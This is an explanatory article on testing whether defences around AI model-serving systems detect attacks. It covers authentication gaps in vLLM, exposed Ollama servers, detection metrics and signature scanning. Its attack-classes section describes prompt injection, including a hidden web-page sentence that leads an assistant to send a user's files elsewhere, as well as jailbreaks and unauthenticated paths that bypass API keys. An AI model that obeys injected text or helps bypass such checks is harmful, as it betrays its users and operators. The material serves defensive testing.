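# Testing whether the defences around AI model-serving systems detect attacks

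## Model-serving systems, their defences and the ways of testing them

A model-serving system is the server software, gateway and hardware that run a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model and answer requests to it over a network. Chatbots, coding assistants and many search tools send text to such a system, which runs the model on the text and returns the output. An endpoint is a network address at which the system accepts one kind of request, such as generating text or listing the available models. Operators protect the system with access controls, filters, detection rules and monitoring because outsiders can often reach its endpoints, computing time is expensive, and the text that passes through may be confidential.

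Testing those defences means finding out what they do during an attack. Some tests measure a system's weaknesses and others measure its monitoring. These are separate properties, because monitoring can miss an intruder in a system with no known weakness or report every attempt to exploit a system with several.

### The path of a request

A company might run an AI assistant for its staff. An employee types a question into a client, the program on the employee's machine. The client sends the question to the company's gateway, along with a key, a secret string that identifies the sender. A gateway is a server that receives requests and passes them to the right model. LiteLLM is a gateway that companies can host themselves. It gives applications a single endpoint for models from more than 100 providers, and administrators can issue each user, team or project a virtual key with its own list of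 models, budget and rate limit (a cap on requests in a given time).

The gateway or the server behind it then checks the key, a step called authentication. *Chapter 12. Configuring API key authentication*, from the software company Red Hat, describes a set-up in which a request without a key gets the reply "401 Unauthorized" and one with a wrong key gets "403 Forbidden". Red Hat regards this as only basic protection.

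An API key may protect only part of an inference server, a program that loads a model and runs it on incoming requests. According to the *Security* guide for vLLM, one such server, the key protects only endpoints whose addresses begin with certain prefixes. Other endpoints accept requests without the key, including some that run the model and some that pause it or replace its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The developers recommend putting vLLM behind a reverse proxy, a server that forwards only approved kinds of request and adds its own authentication, rate limits and logging. OpenVINO Model Server, another inference server, has no access restrictions on its endpoints, and its *Security Considerations* also advises operators to put a proxy or load balancer in front of it.

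Many model-serving systems have no defences in front of them. Ollama is a program for running language models on one's own machine, and according to Ollama, its local interface requires no authentication. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains how these private servers end up on the public internet. A standard installation accepts connections only from the same machine, but the official package for Docker, a tool for running software in containers, accepts them from any network, and tutorials often tell users to configure the standard installation to do the same. The researchers scanned the internet daily for a year and found 16,059 exposed addresses on the last day, 13 February 2026. Such a server has no filter or gateway log unless its owner adds them.

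In the company's system, the request next goes through an input filter, or guardrail, which uses a set of patterns or a second model to check the text for forbidden content, personal data or signs of an attack. LiteLLM lets operators run a filter before, during or after the model call. Running it before the call delays every answer. Running it during the call avoids that delay, but the model starts work before the filter has returned a result. Operators must also decide what happens when the filter fails. With PromptGuard, one of the filters that LiteLLM supports, the gateway blocks requests by default if it cannot reach the filter, but operators can change the setting to let unchecked requests through.

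The inference server runs the model. Triton Inference Server, which NVIDIA develops for models from many machine-learning frameworks, passes each request to that model's scheduler. The scheduler may combine it with other requests into a batch, and the backend runs the model on the batch and returns the outputs. vLLM does the same work for large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots. *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (2025), which concerns a programming language also named Triton, describes vLLM as the de facto industry standard. It also gives the economic reason for inference servers: many users share one copy of the model, which the operator loads only once. Requests can share memory too. The server's key-value (KV) cache holds intermediate results for text it has already processed, and the server can reuse them when another request begins with the same text.

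The model produces its answer piece by piece, sometimes after calling tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. An output filter checks the answer before the client receives it. The gateway logs the cost, duration, team, key and model of each request and can forward these records to monitoring software. Many companies collect these logs in a central system alongside logs from firewalls and other machines. Detectors search the collected logs and raise alerts. A detector is any rule, classifier or model that labels a request, session, file or log entry as hostile or harmless.

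### Four classes of attack

Where an attack leaves traces along this path depends on what the attacker exploits. Some attackers exploit flaws in the server software. *Here is a GIFT* (2026), a paper on keeping users' data apart in LLM serving, cites reports of remote code execution in both vLLM and Triton, which could let an outsider run commands on the machine. One vLLM report concerns messages containing a packed Python object, which can run hidden code when the server unpacks it. A signature, a fixed pattern that identifies a known attack or weakness, may match such traffic if the detector monitors the right channel. The flawed function belonged to vLLM's internal messaging, so a gateway that handles only users' requests would not carry those messages. A firewall could block them, and a network monitor could flag them.

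Valid requests can trigger other flaws. For *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a program that sends overlapping streams of valid requests to vLLM and to SGLang, another inference server, and looks for failures. They reported 15 potential vulnerabilities, of which the servers' developers had confirmed 10. In one case, a request that used only documented settings made unrelated users wait 1,361 times as long for the first piece of their answers and then stalled those answers completely, while the server reported no error. A detector that looks for malformed requests would miss this request, but monitoring delays and resource use could detect its effect.

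An attacker with stolen credentials does not need to exploit a flaw. For example, someone could find the company's key in published source code and use it to run their own prompts at the company's expense, which security researchers call LLMjacking. Authentication rejects a missing or invented key but accepts a stolen one because it is valid. The theft is more likely to show up in the gateway's records of spending and request rates, since daily spending on a key may suddenly jump from a few dollars to thousands. An open Ollama server has no credentials to steal, and an intruder's request looks like the owner's.

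Attackers can also manipulate the model through its input. In prompt injection, an attacker places text in the input to make the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. For example, an employee might ask the assistant to summarise a web page that contains a hidden sentence telling the assistant to send the employee's files elsewhere. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and words a request so that the model gives an answer its developer trained it to refuse. Authentication does not help against either attack, because the account is genuine. Input and output filters may recognise the attacker's text or the model's response to it.

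The first of these filters is less dependable when the model uses tools. If the inference server runs the browser itself, a fetched page can enter the model's input behind the gateway, after the filter has checked the user's question. The remaining defence is to monitor what the tools do. vLLM's developers point out that their optional demonstration tool for running code has no network isolation by default, so a model influenced by injected text could write code that contacts the company's internal services. Network monitoring could catch that connection even if every text filter had passed the page.

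Attackers can also copy a model's abilities by sending it many questions and training their own model on the answers. Researchers call this distillation or model extraction. Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, cites a disclosure by the AI company Anthropic of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, or roughly 670 per account, which a busy customer could also produce. Each question may be harmless, in which case a filter that reads one request at a time has nothing to match.

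Lee argues that detectors should assess whole sessions, because a single request carries almost no information. The spacing of requests, their daily rhythm and the number of refusals are more informative. Detecting a campaign spread over many accounts also requires comparing accounts, which Lee's detector does not attempt. Lee tested the detector on simulated traffic, so the argument is a reasonable guide to where evidence might be, but it does not prove that real detectors find it there.

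Corruption of a model's training data falls outside these classes. It happens before the model goes into service, and an operator cannot undo it at the gateway.

### Blocked, flagged, recorded or unseen

The words "caught" and "missed" are often used to describe how a defence handled an attack, but they cover at least four outcomes. A defence blocks an attack when it stops the attempt before the attacker achieves their goal, as when the gateway rejects a wrong key or vLLM rejects a request over a set resource limit.

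A defence flags an attack in time if its alert reaches a person or an automatic response that can still limit the damage. The time available depends on the attack. An alert after one day is useful against a copying campaign that lasts for weeks, but too late to stop an intruder who needs ten minutes to take a file. The alert must also reach the right team. In Lee's hypothetical company, the security team handles stolen keys, the trust and safety team handles jailbreaks, and the legal and policy team handles distillation.

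Some attacks are logged, but nobody acts on the log. Operators can choose to run the filter in LiteLLM's *EnkryptAI Guardrails* in monitor mode, which logs every violation and blocks none, so an attack may go unnoticed unless someone reads the log. The log may also show little sign of an attack. In a crash that Zhao and colleagues traced in SGLang, the server kept answering unrelated requests after the trigger, and its logs showed normal processing until the failure.

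An attack goes unseen when no defence registers it. For example, an intruder who connects directly to an unprotected endpoint on the inference server bypasses the gateway, so the filters do not check the intruder's requests and the gateway does not log them.

A test that merges these outcomes can make a defence look worse or better than it is. If the tester counts alerts, an attempt that was blocked without an alert looks like a failure of the defence. Counting successful attacks instead can credit the defence for attempts that failed for another reason, such as when the model refused the request and no detector responded. The attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve their goal) therefore cannot replace the detection rate (the share of real attacks that the defence flags).

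### The two uses of signatures

A defence can use signatures. For example, intrusion detection software compares passing traffic with the pattern in a rule and raises an alert when they match.

A signature can also be part of an evaluation. A scanner compares a server's version number with a list of versions that have known flaws, or an auditor checks that the company has a detection rule for each attack technique on a list. Neither exercise triggers a rule. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, publishes ATT&CK, a catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against computer networks. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 703 detection strategies and 1,770 analytics, or pieces of detection logic, in the part of the October release that covers company networks. A company could have a rule for every one of them and still not know whether its rules work, because a rule may depend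 on a log that the server never writes or search a field that an update has renamed.

### What each kind of test touches

Four methods of testing recur in the research, and they differ in how much of the system takes part.

| Method | What it touches | Does an attack take place? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static signature scanning | Responses to harmless requests, files, settings or captured traffic, which the tester compares with a list of signatures | No | Whether any defence would respond to an attack |
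| Log replay | Detection rules, to which the tester feeds the recorded logs of an attack | No, only its record | Whether the serving system would have written those logs |
| Attack replay | The running system and its defences, to which the tester sends previously recorded attacks | Yes | How the defences handle attacks unlike the recorded ones |
| Test with an adaptive attacker | The running system and its defences, whose responses the attacker uses to change the next attempt | Yes, in changing form | What a more skilled or patient attacker would achieve |

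Help Net Security's *AIMap* describes an open-source program by Aashiq Ramachandran of the security company Bishop Fox. The program combines scanning with live attacks. Its read-only scanning part looks up AI endpoints in an index of internet-facing machines, sends them ordinary requests and identifies the software from the replies. It records a server as open if the server answers a request for its list of models, and as checking credentials if the reply is 401 or 403. The released version cannot detect a server that checks credentials on one path but not on another. vLLM's guide describes this arrangement, so a scanner of this type could class a partly open vLLM server as protected.

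AIMap's other part sends real attacks, including prompt injections, but only after the operator switches it on and confirms the target. To test whether the defences detect these attacks, the tester also needs the defender's alerts and logs. From the attacker's side, the tester can see whether an attack worked, but a detected attack and an undetected one can produce the same reply.

In log replay, an engineer runs a new detection rule over the log of an earlier intrusion to see whether the rule fires. This does not involve running the server or the model, so it is safe and takes few resources, and an unchanged rule gives the same result each time.

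Replaying a recorded attack does not always reproduce its effect. Zhao and colleagues, who use replay to confirm software faults, take several precautions against this. Their program records each request's timing and content, because some failures occur only when particular requests overlap. It replays suspicious sequences with the randomness of the model's word choice switched off, and it accepts certain cache anomalies only if they recur in at least two-thirds of the repeated runs. A tester who replayed an attack only once, with different timing, might credit a defence with stopping it when the attack had simply failed to recur. Replay can also cause the damage being tested for, which is a reason to run it against a copy of the system.

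A recording is fixed in advance, but real attackers can adapt as they go. In a test with an adaptive attacker, a person or program uses each refusal, error or changed answer to choose the next attempt. The result depends on the attacker's skill and the number of attempts as well as the defence, so it means little unless the testers also report the attacker's skill and how many attempts were made.

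### MITRE ATLAS and breach and attack simulation

All of these methods need a list of attacks to test. The usual list for AI is ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. MITRE (2023) describes it as a living knowledge base of attackers' tactics and techniques, drawn from observed attacks and realistic demonstrations. A tactic is an attacker's aim at some stage of an attack, such as gaining access to a model, and a technique is a way of achieving it. MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK and intends the two to complement each other.

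The ATLAS catalogue has grown quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques under 15 tactics in the September 2025 edition. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* counts 16 tactics and about 101 techniques, or about 170 with sub-techniques, in the May 2026 release. EC-Council, a training organisation, gives the figure as 170 techniques, without separating out sub-techniques. A claim that a product "covers" some share of ATLAS therefore means little without the release and counting method. Even with both, the claim is weak, because a single entry such as prompt injection includes an unlimited number of possible texts, and a detector that recognises one may miss another.

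MITRE also grades the evidence behind each technique, which helps a tester who wants to begin with attacks that criminals already use. The grade "Feasible", for example, means that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting. The division of labour with ATT&CK has become less clear. Version 20 of ATT&CK, dated 13 October 2026, added prompt injection and data theft through AI agents, according to the Japanese trade report *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026).

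The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on common terms. Its draft taxonomy in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of a system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The draft concentrates on agentic systems, in which models act through tools. The deadline for comments is 18 December 2026 (NIST, 2026). ATLAS is more practical for testers than the NIST taxonomy because its entries describe actions that a tester can imitate.

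Security teams were already using breach and attack simulation to test whether their defences detect attacks before language models came into wide use. It runs simulated attacks against an organisation's own systems, automatically and on a schedule, and reports which security controls failed to respond. It differs from vulnerability scanning, which looks for weaknesses, and from red teaming, in which human experts play the attacker in more depth but less often. Most breach and attack simulation replays attacks from a prepared playbook, although some newer products choose their next step based on what they find.

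MITRE has extended the practice to AI systems. In early 2023 the ATLAS team released Arsenal and Almanac, two plug-ins for CALDERA, MITRE's existing tool for imitating attackers. Security teams can use them to run ATLAS techniques as simulated attacks. Cunningham (2026) reports that a later joint project with industry added more techniques, case studies and ways to emulate attacks.

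## How detection is scored

Breach and attack simulation shows which attacks in a set the defences detected, but not how often those defences raise alerts over harmless traffic. A detector that flagged every request would get a perfect score. Scoring a detector therefore requires both attacks and harmless events, each correctly labelled.

### Detection rate, false-positive rate and precision

Every event in such a test falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is an attack that the detector flags, and a false negative (FN) is an attack that it misses. A false positive (FP) is a harmless event that the detector flags, and a true negative (TN) is a harmless event that it lets pass. Three rates follow from these counts:

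Detection rate (recall) = TP / (TP + FN)

False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

The detection rate depends only on the attacks in the test and the false-positive rate only on the harmless events, so neither changes when attacks become rarer. Precision does change, because it mixes the two. Let R be the detection rate, F the false-positive rate and b the base rate, the share of all events that are attacks. Flagged attacks then make up a share b × R of all events, and flagged harmless events make up a share (1 − b) × F. Precision is the flagged attacks divided by everything flagged:

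Precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F)

This is Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of an alert given an attack into the probability of an attack given an alert.

Suppose a company's gateway receives 1,000,000 requests a day and 1 in 10,000 is an attack. That makes 100 attacks and 999,900 harmless requests. A detector with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 95 of the attacks and 9,999 of the harmless requests, so its precision is 95 / 10,094, or about 0.9%. An analyst who spent five minutes on each alert would need more than 800 hours to review one day's alerts.

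Improving recall hardly raises precision, which would still be only 1% if the detector caught all 100 attacks. Reducing the false-positive rate to 0.05% leaves about 500 false alerts a day and raises precision to about 16%. The table shows how precision varies when recall is fixed at 95%.

| Base rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 16% |
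| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0095% | 50% |
| 1 in 20 | 1% | 83% |
| 1 in 2 | 1% | 99% |

The last row shows the result of a test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless requests. The 99% precision is correct for that test, but the same detector would have a precision of 0.9% at the company's gateway.

Nobody knows the base rate for most model-serving systems. Lee assumes that attacks make up between 0.01% and 5% of requests to a commercial provider, and uses the lower figure to calculate how much training data a detector needs. Those limits correspond to the first and fourth rows of the table, so the same detector could be useless or good depending only on the base rate.

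Accuracy, the share of all events that a detector labels correctly, is a poor measure when attacks are rare. At the company's gateway, a detector that never raised an alert would be 99.99% accurate.

### Axelsson and the base-rate fallacy

People often ignore the base rate when they interpret a test result, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) applied this idea to intrusion detection software and argued that false alarms limit the software's usefulness more than missed attacks do.

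A longer version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, uses the example of a small site with a few dozen users and about 1,000,000 log records a day. Axelsson assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, and treated every ten records as one event. Intrusions then make up 2 of 100,000 daily events. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With a more realistic detection rate of 70% and the same false-positive rate, 58% of alarms would be real. A false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce only about 100 false alarms a day, but 98% of all alarms would be false. Axelsson expected the security officer to stop paying attention to alarms long before the proportion of false ones got that high.

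He then compared his requirement with published test results. The two detectors he classed as anomaly-based, which flag unusual behaviour, had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. The best signature-based detector in a large evaluation for DARPA, the American defence research agency, came close to the requirement. But that evaluation used simulated traffic, and detection rates fell sharply when the testers introduced attacks new to the detectors.

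Axelsson acknowledged that his figures for the number of intrusions were guesses. He also found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate, so he relied on research about operators of power stations and factories. These gaps affect the exact requirement, but the formula holds for any base rate. Axelsson did not claim that good detectors were impossible, and wrote that proving them impossible would take as much work as proving them possible.

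One response is to check each alert with a second detector. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, it would keep about 90 real alerts and 100 false ones from the 10,094 raised by the company's gateway. Precision would rise to 47% and recall would fall to 90%. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because two filters may flag the same harmless text. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that researchers should analyse false positives as thoroughly as successful detections. Such analysis could show whether two detectors make the same mistakes.

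### Thresholds and test traffic

Many detectors give each event a score and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless events. A detection rate therefore means little unless the tester also reports the false-positive rate at the same threshold. Axelsson points out that signatures involve a similar trade-off, because a more general pattern matches more variations of an attack but also more harmless traffic.

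Researchers often plot the share of attacks caught against the false-positive rate at every threshold, which gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. This curve can make a detector look better than it is when attacks are rare. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, give an example with 100 harmless events for every attack. The ROC curve looks excellent because the detector catches 99% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, but at that threshold the detector raises 100 false alerts for every 99 correct ones. They recommend plotting precision against recall, or comparing ROC curves only up to a false-positive rate that an operator could manage.

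Some work on prompt injection already scores detectors in a similar way. In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) judged many existing detectors unsuitable for practical deployment and built a benchmark, a standard set of test cases, to evaluate detectors at low false-positive rates. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) compared several models under different operating conditions and found that none was best in all of them. Results also depended heavily on the threshold, so a detector that generally ranks attacks above harmless prompts may still do badly at the threshold an operator needs.

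Testers who try many thresholds on the test data and report the best one distort the result, because they have fitted the detector to the test. Arp and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold on separate data. Even then, the same threshold may give a different false-positive rate on an operator's traffic if that traffic differs greatly from the test traffic. For example, a filter tested on casual conversation might flag many harmless requests at a security company whose staff paste attack samples into their assistant and ask for explanations.

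Arp and colleagues measured a related effect in detectors of malicious Android apps. They combined 10,000 harmless apps from the Google Play store with 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app stores. When they replaced the malicious apps with 1,000 malicious ones from Google Play, the recall of one detector, DREBIN, fell from 96% to 85%, while its accuracy fell only from 99% to 98%. The web address of Google Play was among the five features that the detector associated most strongly with harmless apps, so it had partly learned to recognise where an app came from. The same could happen to a prompt-injection detector if its attacks all came from one published collection and its harmless prompts from another.

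*Mind the Gap* (2020) describes earlier work in which malware detectors missed many more malicious programs in real use than in tests. That work attributed the difference to a change in the proportion of malware and to the difficulty of modelling normal programs. An operator can avoid some of these surprises by running a detector on the company's own traffic for a few weeks with blocking switched off and checking a random sample of what it flags and what it passes. The correct labels may be hard to establish because operators' records of past attacks are often late or wrong.

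### Uncertainty in a measured rate

A detector that flags 19 of 20 attacks has a measured detection rate of 95%, but its true rate could be much lower. A detector with a true rate of 80% would flag at least 19 of 20 attacks in about 7% of such tests. Testers should therefore report an interval along with the rate.

The simplest method adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, a measure of how much the result would vary from test to test. For 19 of 20 this gives a range from 85% to 105%, which is impossible at the upper end. The Wilson interval, which the American statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, avoids this problem. It contains every true rate that would put the measured rate within 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error comes from the true rate under consideration. If p is the measured rate, n the number of cases and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are:

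[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

If a detector catches 19 of 20 attacks, the confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from 76% to 99%. The interval is 89% to 98% for 95 of 100 attacks, and 93% to 96% for 950 of 1,000. The measured rate is 95% in all three tests, but only the largest test would give an operator good reason to prefer this detector to one with a true rate of 90%.

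When a detector misses nothing in a test, the rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper confidence limit on its true miss rate. If that rate is m, the probability of no misses in n independent cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for m gives approximately 3/n. A detector that catches 100 attacks out of 100 could therefore still have a true miss rate of about 3%.

The rule also applies to false positives, but the samples have to be much larger. If a filter raises no false alerts on 1,000 harmless requests, its true false-positive rate could still be 0.3%. At the company's gateway, that rate would mean about 3,000 false alerts a day and a precision of about 3%. To rule out a rate above 0.05%, the tester would need about 6,000 harmless requests without a false alert.

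Both methods assume that the cases are independent, which is often untrue of attacks on language models. A tester might write ten attacks and make ten versions of each by changing a few words. If the detector treats all versions of an attack alike, the test contains ten independent cases instead of 100. Even if the detector catches them all, its true miss rate could be as high as about 26% (3/n gives 30%, which is slightly too high for so few cases). The intervals also cover only chance variation among attacks like those in the test, so they don't show how often the detector would miss a new type of attack. If two detectors are tested on the same attacks, their results need a paired comparison instead of two separate intervals.

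### Requests, sessions, accounts and campaigns

The score also depends on what the tester counts. In Lee's simulation, an average campaign to copy a model uses about 12 accounts, and a typical account runs four sessions a day with 33 requests in each. If a detector flags three requests on one day, each from a different account, the tester could report any of these detection rates:

| Unit | Number in the attack | Number flagged | Detection rate |
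|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 1,584 | 3 | 0.2% |
| Session | 48 | 3 | 6% |
| Account | 12 | 3 | 25% |
| Campaign | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The campaign figure is reasonable if staff investigate the alerts and find the other nine accounts. If they only suspend the flagged accounts, three-quarters of the operation continues, and the account figure is more informative.

False positives also accumulate when requests are grouped into sessions. Heavy but legitimate users in Lee's simulation send about 25 requests per session. If a filter has a 1% false-positive rate per request, and one flagged request is enough to flag the session, it will flag about 22% of these users' sessions, assuming its errors are independent. Reporting the detection rate per session beside the false-positive rate per request would therefore make the filter look far better than it is.

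The base rate also changes, because an attacker may send many more requests than an ordinary customer. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* defines the base rate as the proportion of users who are hackers. If that proportion is low, a user who triggers an alert may still be more likely to be a normal user than a hacker, so acting on every alert is expensive. The paper proposes waiting-time policies for deciding how to respond. Waiting may produce more evidence, but it also gives a real attacker more time.

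Axelsson faced the same difficulty when he chose ten log records as his unit. A false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 produces one false alarm a day if it applies to groups of ten records, and ten a day if it applies to single records. He noted that researchers must also decide how much data a detector may examine before an intrusion counts as missed.

The most useful unit for scoring is usually the one the defence acts on. A filter that blocks requests should be scored per request, and a system that disables keys per key. Lee points out that averaging over an account's whole history can hide when an attack begins.

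### Time to detection

An alert after one minute and an alert after three months count equally towards the detection rate. In Lee's simulation, the main phase of a campaign to copy a model lasts a median of about 33 days, while the median delay before a session is labelled is about 90 days. The operator would therefore usually confirm such a campaign after it had ended. Lee set these values by hand, so they illustrate the problem rather than measure it.

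Testers need to separately record the time from the start of an attack to the first alert. They should state when the clock starts, because an intruder may enter a system several days before doing anything harmful. They should also include attacks the detector never finds. Suppose a detector finds four of ten attacks after two minutes, finds three after one day and misses the other three. The median detection time is two minutes for the seven attacks it finds, but one day when all ten are counted.

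Another measure is the share of attacks found before a deadline. For example, a detector might find 70% of attacks overall but 40% within ten minutes. The right deadline depends on the attack. The deadline also limits the choice of counting unit, because a detector that assesses complete sessions cannot stop an attack that succeeds partway through one.

### Sommer and Paxson on anomaly detection

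An operator who lacks examples of attacks can train a detector on harmless traffic alone and flag whatever looks unusual. In principle, this catches new attacks. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), the computer scientists Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued that detecting attacks this way is much harder than most other uses of machine learning. *Mind the Gap* summarises their argument as six challenges.

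Machine learning is better at finding similarities than differences. A spam filter learns from many examples of spam and of ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector has to recognise attacks without having seen any. Errors also do more harm in intrusion detection than in an online shop's book recommendations, because a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed intrusion may be a disaster. Sommer and Paxson also described a semantic gap between a detector's result and its meaning for the operator. A detector may correctly flag a session as unusual, but the analyst must still find out whether it is hostile.

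Normal traffic also varies enormously. On a model-serving system, a new customer, an overnight batch job or an update to a popular client could all produce patterns the detector has never seen. The last two challenges are that sound evaluation is difficult and that attackers try to avoid detection. According to *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026), Sommer and Paxson saw the closed-world assumption as the central failure, in that researchers train and test detectors on benchmark data that lacks the diversity of real traffic.

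Arp and colleagues accept much of this but argue that the problems are not unique to intrusion detection. They reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences, on subjects from malware to online scams, and found at least three of ten common mistakes in every one. Unrepresentative data at least partly affected 90% of the papers, and more than half relied at least partly on laboratory tests alone. Many of the papers used labelled attacks, so having examples of attacks does not solve the problems of evaluation. Better experiments can correct some of the mistakes. In a survey of authors about the review, 77% of respondents agreed that the base-rate fallacy is frequent in security papers, and 46% thought it easy to avoid. Only 49 of 135 authors responded, and they may have been more sympathetic to the review than the rest.

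Even with better experiments, normal traffic is still varied and attackers are still inventive. When the 2010 paper won an award in 2020, Sommer said the challenges "remain largely the same today". The statement comes from a press release by Corelight (2020), the network-security company he and Paxson helped found, so it is not an independent assessment.

Other researchers have tried to narrow the semantic gap by making detectors easier to understand. *IDSForge* (2026) criticises anomaly detectors that reduce everything to a single score, because their boundary of normal behaviour is hard to interpret and goes out of date as traffic changes. It proposes a detector that learns rules from harmless traffic and explains its decisions. *DeepWeave* (2026) combines learned traffic patterns with validated rules to make detection easier to inspect and adapt. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion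 Detection* cites the weaknesses identified by Axelsson and by Sommer and Paxson as a reason to use systems that look up relevant information and reason about it. As its title indicates, attackers may poison that information or inject instructions into it.

Explaining alerts does not change a detector's precision, but it can reduce the time analysts lose to false alerts. With 95% recall and a 0.05% false-positive rate, the company's detector raises about 595 alerts a day, which take about 50 hours to review at five minutes each. If clear explanations cut the review time to 30 seconds per alert, one analyst could review them all in about five hours.

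## What static signature scanning finds and misses

A static signature scan can examine a server's reply to an ordinary request, the text a user sends to a model, or a file a developer downloads with a model. How well the scan works depends largely on how much the material it examines can vary. A version number has one correct form, but an attacker can phrase the same instruction to a model in countless ways.

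### Identifying a server from its replies

A scan of an endpoint can show which product is running, sometimes which version, and whether the server checks credentials. Bishop Fox's *Introducing AIMap* describes a program built to find out what an attacker could see and do on exposed AI systems. The program starts with 32 preset searches of Shodan, an index of machines on the public internet. It then checks each result with live requests and with templates for the scanner Nuclei. Each template is a short text file that describes a request and the reply to look for.

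Some products are easy to recognise. Help Net Security reports that an Ollama server's root page contains a fixed sentence naming the product, vLLM has a path that returns version information, and LiteLLM's name appears in its reply to a health check. Praetorian's *Julius*, another open-source program, uses similar requests to identify more than 17 AI platforms. It identifies only the server software, and does not look for weaknesses or try to identify the model.

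Other servers are harder to tell apart because they imitate OpenAI's interface so that programs written for OpenAI's service also work with them. They list their models at the same path, /v1/models, and often use the same range of ports. A reply from that path shows that the machine serves models but not which product it runs. AIMap therefore tries product-specific requests first and uses the shared path only if they fail. It has no specific fingerprint for Triton, LM Studio, Jan or the server built into llama.cpp, so it reports their OpenAI-compatible endpoints under a general label. The owner then knows that strangers can reach the server, but not which product's known flaws to check for.

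AIMap treats a reply of 200, the code for an accepted request, as a sign that the server has no authentication. A refusal (401 or 403) may include a header describing the credentials the server requires, which AIMap uses to distinguish passwords, API keys and other methods. Ramachandran, who wrote the program, said an Ollama server replying 200 belongs in a different risk class from a vLLM server replying 401, even if both are visible from the internet.

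The program combines these findings into a score from 0 to 10. Missing authentication, missing encryption, leaked system prompts (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and access to powerful tools raise the score, and dangerous combinations of these weaknesses raise it further. Bishop Fox considers scores above 7 typical of systems that attackers can exploit. The score does not measure whether the company would notice an intruder.

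Scanning is fast enough to survey large parts of the internet. One scan in a Bishop Fox demonstration found nearly 2,000 live AI endpoints in 50 countries, 91% of them without authentication. The demonstration also gives a figure of more than 175,000 exposed Ollama servers, about 11 times as many as Xu and colleagues found on the last day of their survey. The two counts may cover different periods or use different definitions of a server, so neither is a reliable total.

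### Authentication that covers only some paths

A reply from one path is weak evidence of whether the others are open. AIMap would wrongly class a server as open if its operator left the list of models public but required a key to run them. Wrongly classing an open server as protected is more dangerous, and vLLM's design makes that mistake easy to make.

According to vLLM's current security guide, the API key protects only paths that start with /v1, /v2, /inference or /cohere. AIMap requests the list of models, which is under /v1, so a vLLM server with a key rejects the request. But the path /invocations runs the same model functions without a key, which the developers call "particularly concerning".

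The set of paths that require the key also changes between releases. An older edition of vLLM's guide lists only /v1, and a later edition adds /v2 and /inference. The later edition also contradicts itself, because it lists one text-generation path both as requiring the key and as one an attacker could use to avoid it. An operator could check which is correct by sending that path a harmless request without a key.

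AIMap cannot yet find this kind of gap, although Ramachandran plans to add the feature. The scanner would request several paths without a key and compare the replies. However, some open paths change the server's state, and requesting the one that pauses the model could interrupt every user. A scanner that must stay read-only can therefore test only the paths that don't change the server's state.

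A fixed list of paths would also be incomplete. Some vLLM paths exist only when an operator turns on a development setting. Plug-ins can add paths under any name, and a malicious or faulty plug-in can silently replace the behaviour of an existing path. vLLM also offers an optional second interface on a separate port, with no authentication.

The operator can check a server's paths more thoroughly and safely than an outside scanner can. vLLM's developers suggest reviewing the server's list of paths after it starts, which includes any that plug-ins have added. The operator can then test each path on a copy of the system, where an accidental pause does no harm.

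### Matching versions with known flaws

Signatures are most precise when they identify a published flaw. *CVE-2026-48746*, in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a fault in vLLM versions from 0.3.0 until 0.22.0 that allowed callers to use vLLM without the configured key. A scanner can read the server's version number without a key and compare it with that range.

The version check would catch a weakness that the reply code does not reveal. A server running version 0.21 might refuse an ordinary request that has no key, so AIMap's authentication test would class it as protected. The version check needs only one harmless request and gives the same result each time, and the operator can fix the weakness by installing a newer version.

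A match does not prove that an attack would work. Vendors sometimes repair an old version without changing its number, and this fault partly concerns how vLLM's web framework trusts the web server that passes requests to it. A tester would have to examine the particular installation to be certain. A missing match proves even less, because a proxy may block the version path and leave an outside scanner with nothing to compare. This would happen if the operator follows the developers' advice to forward only approved paths. The operator can avoid the problem by checking the installed software from inside the network.

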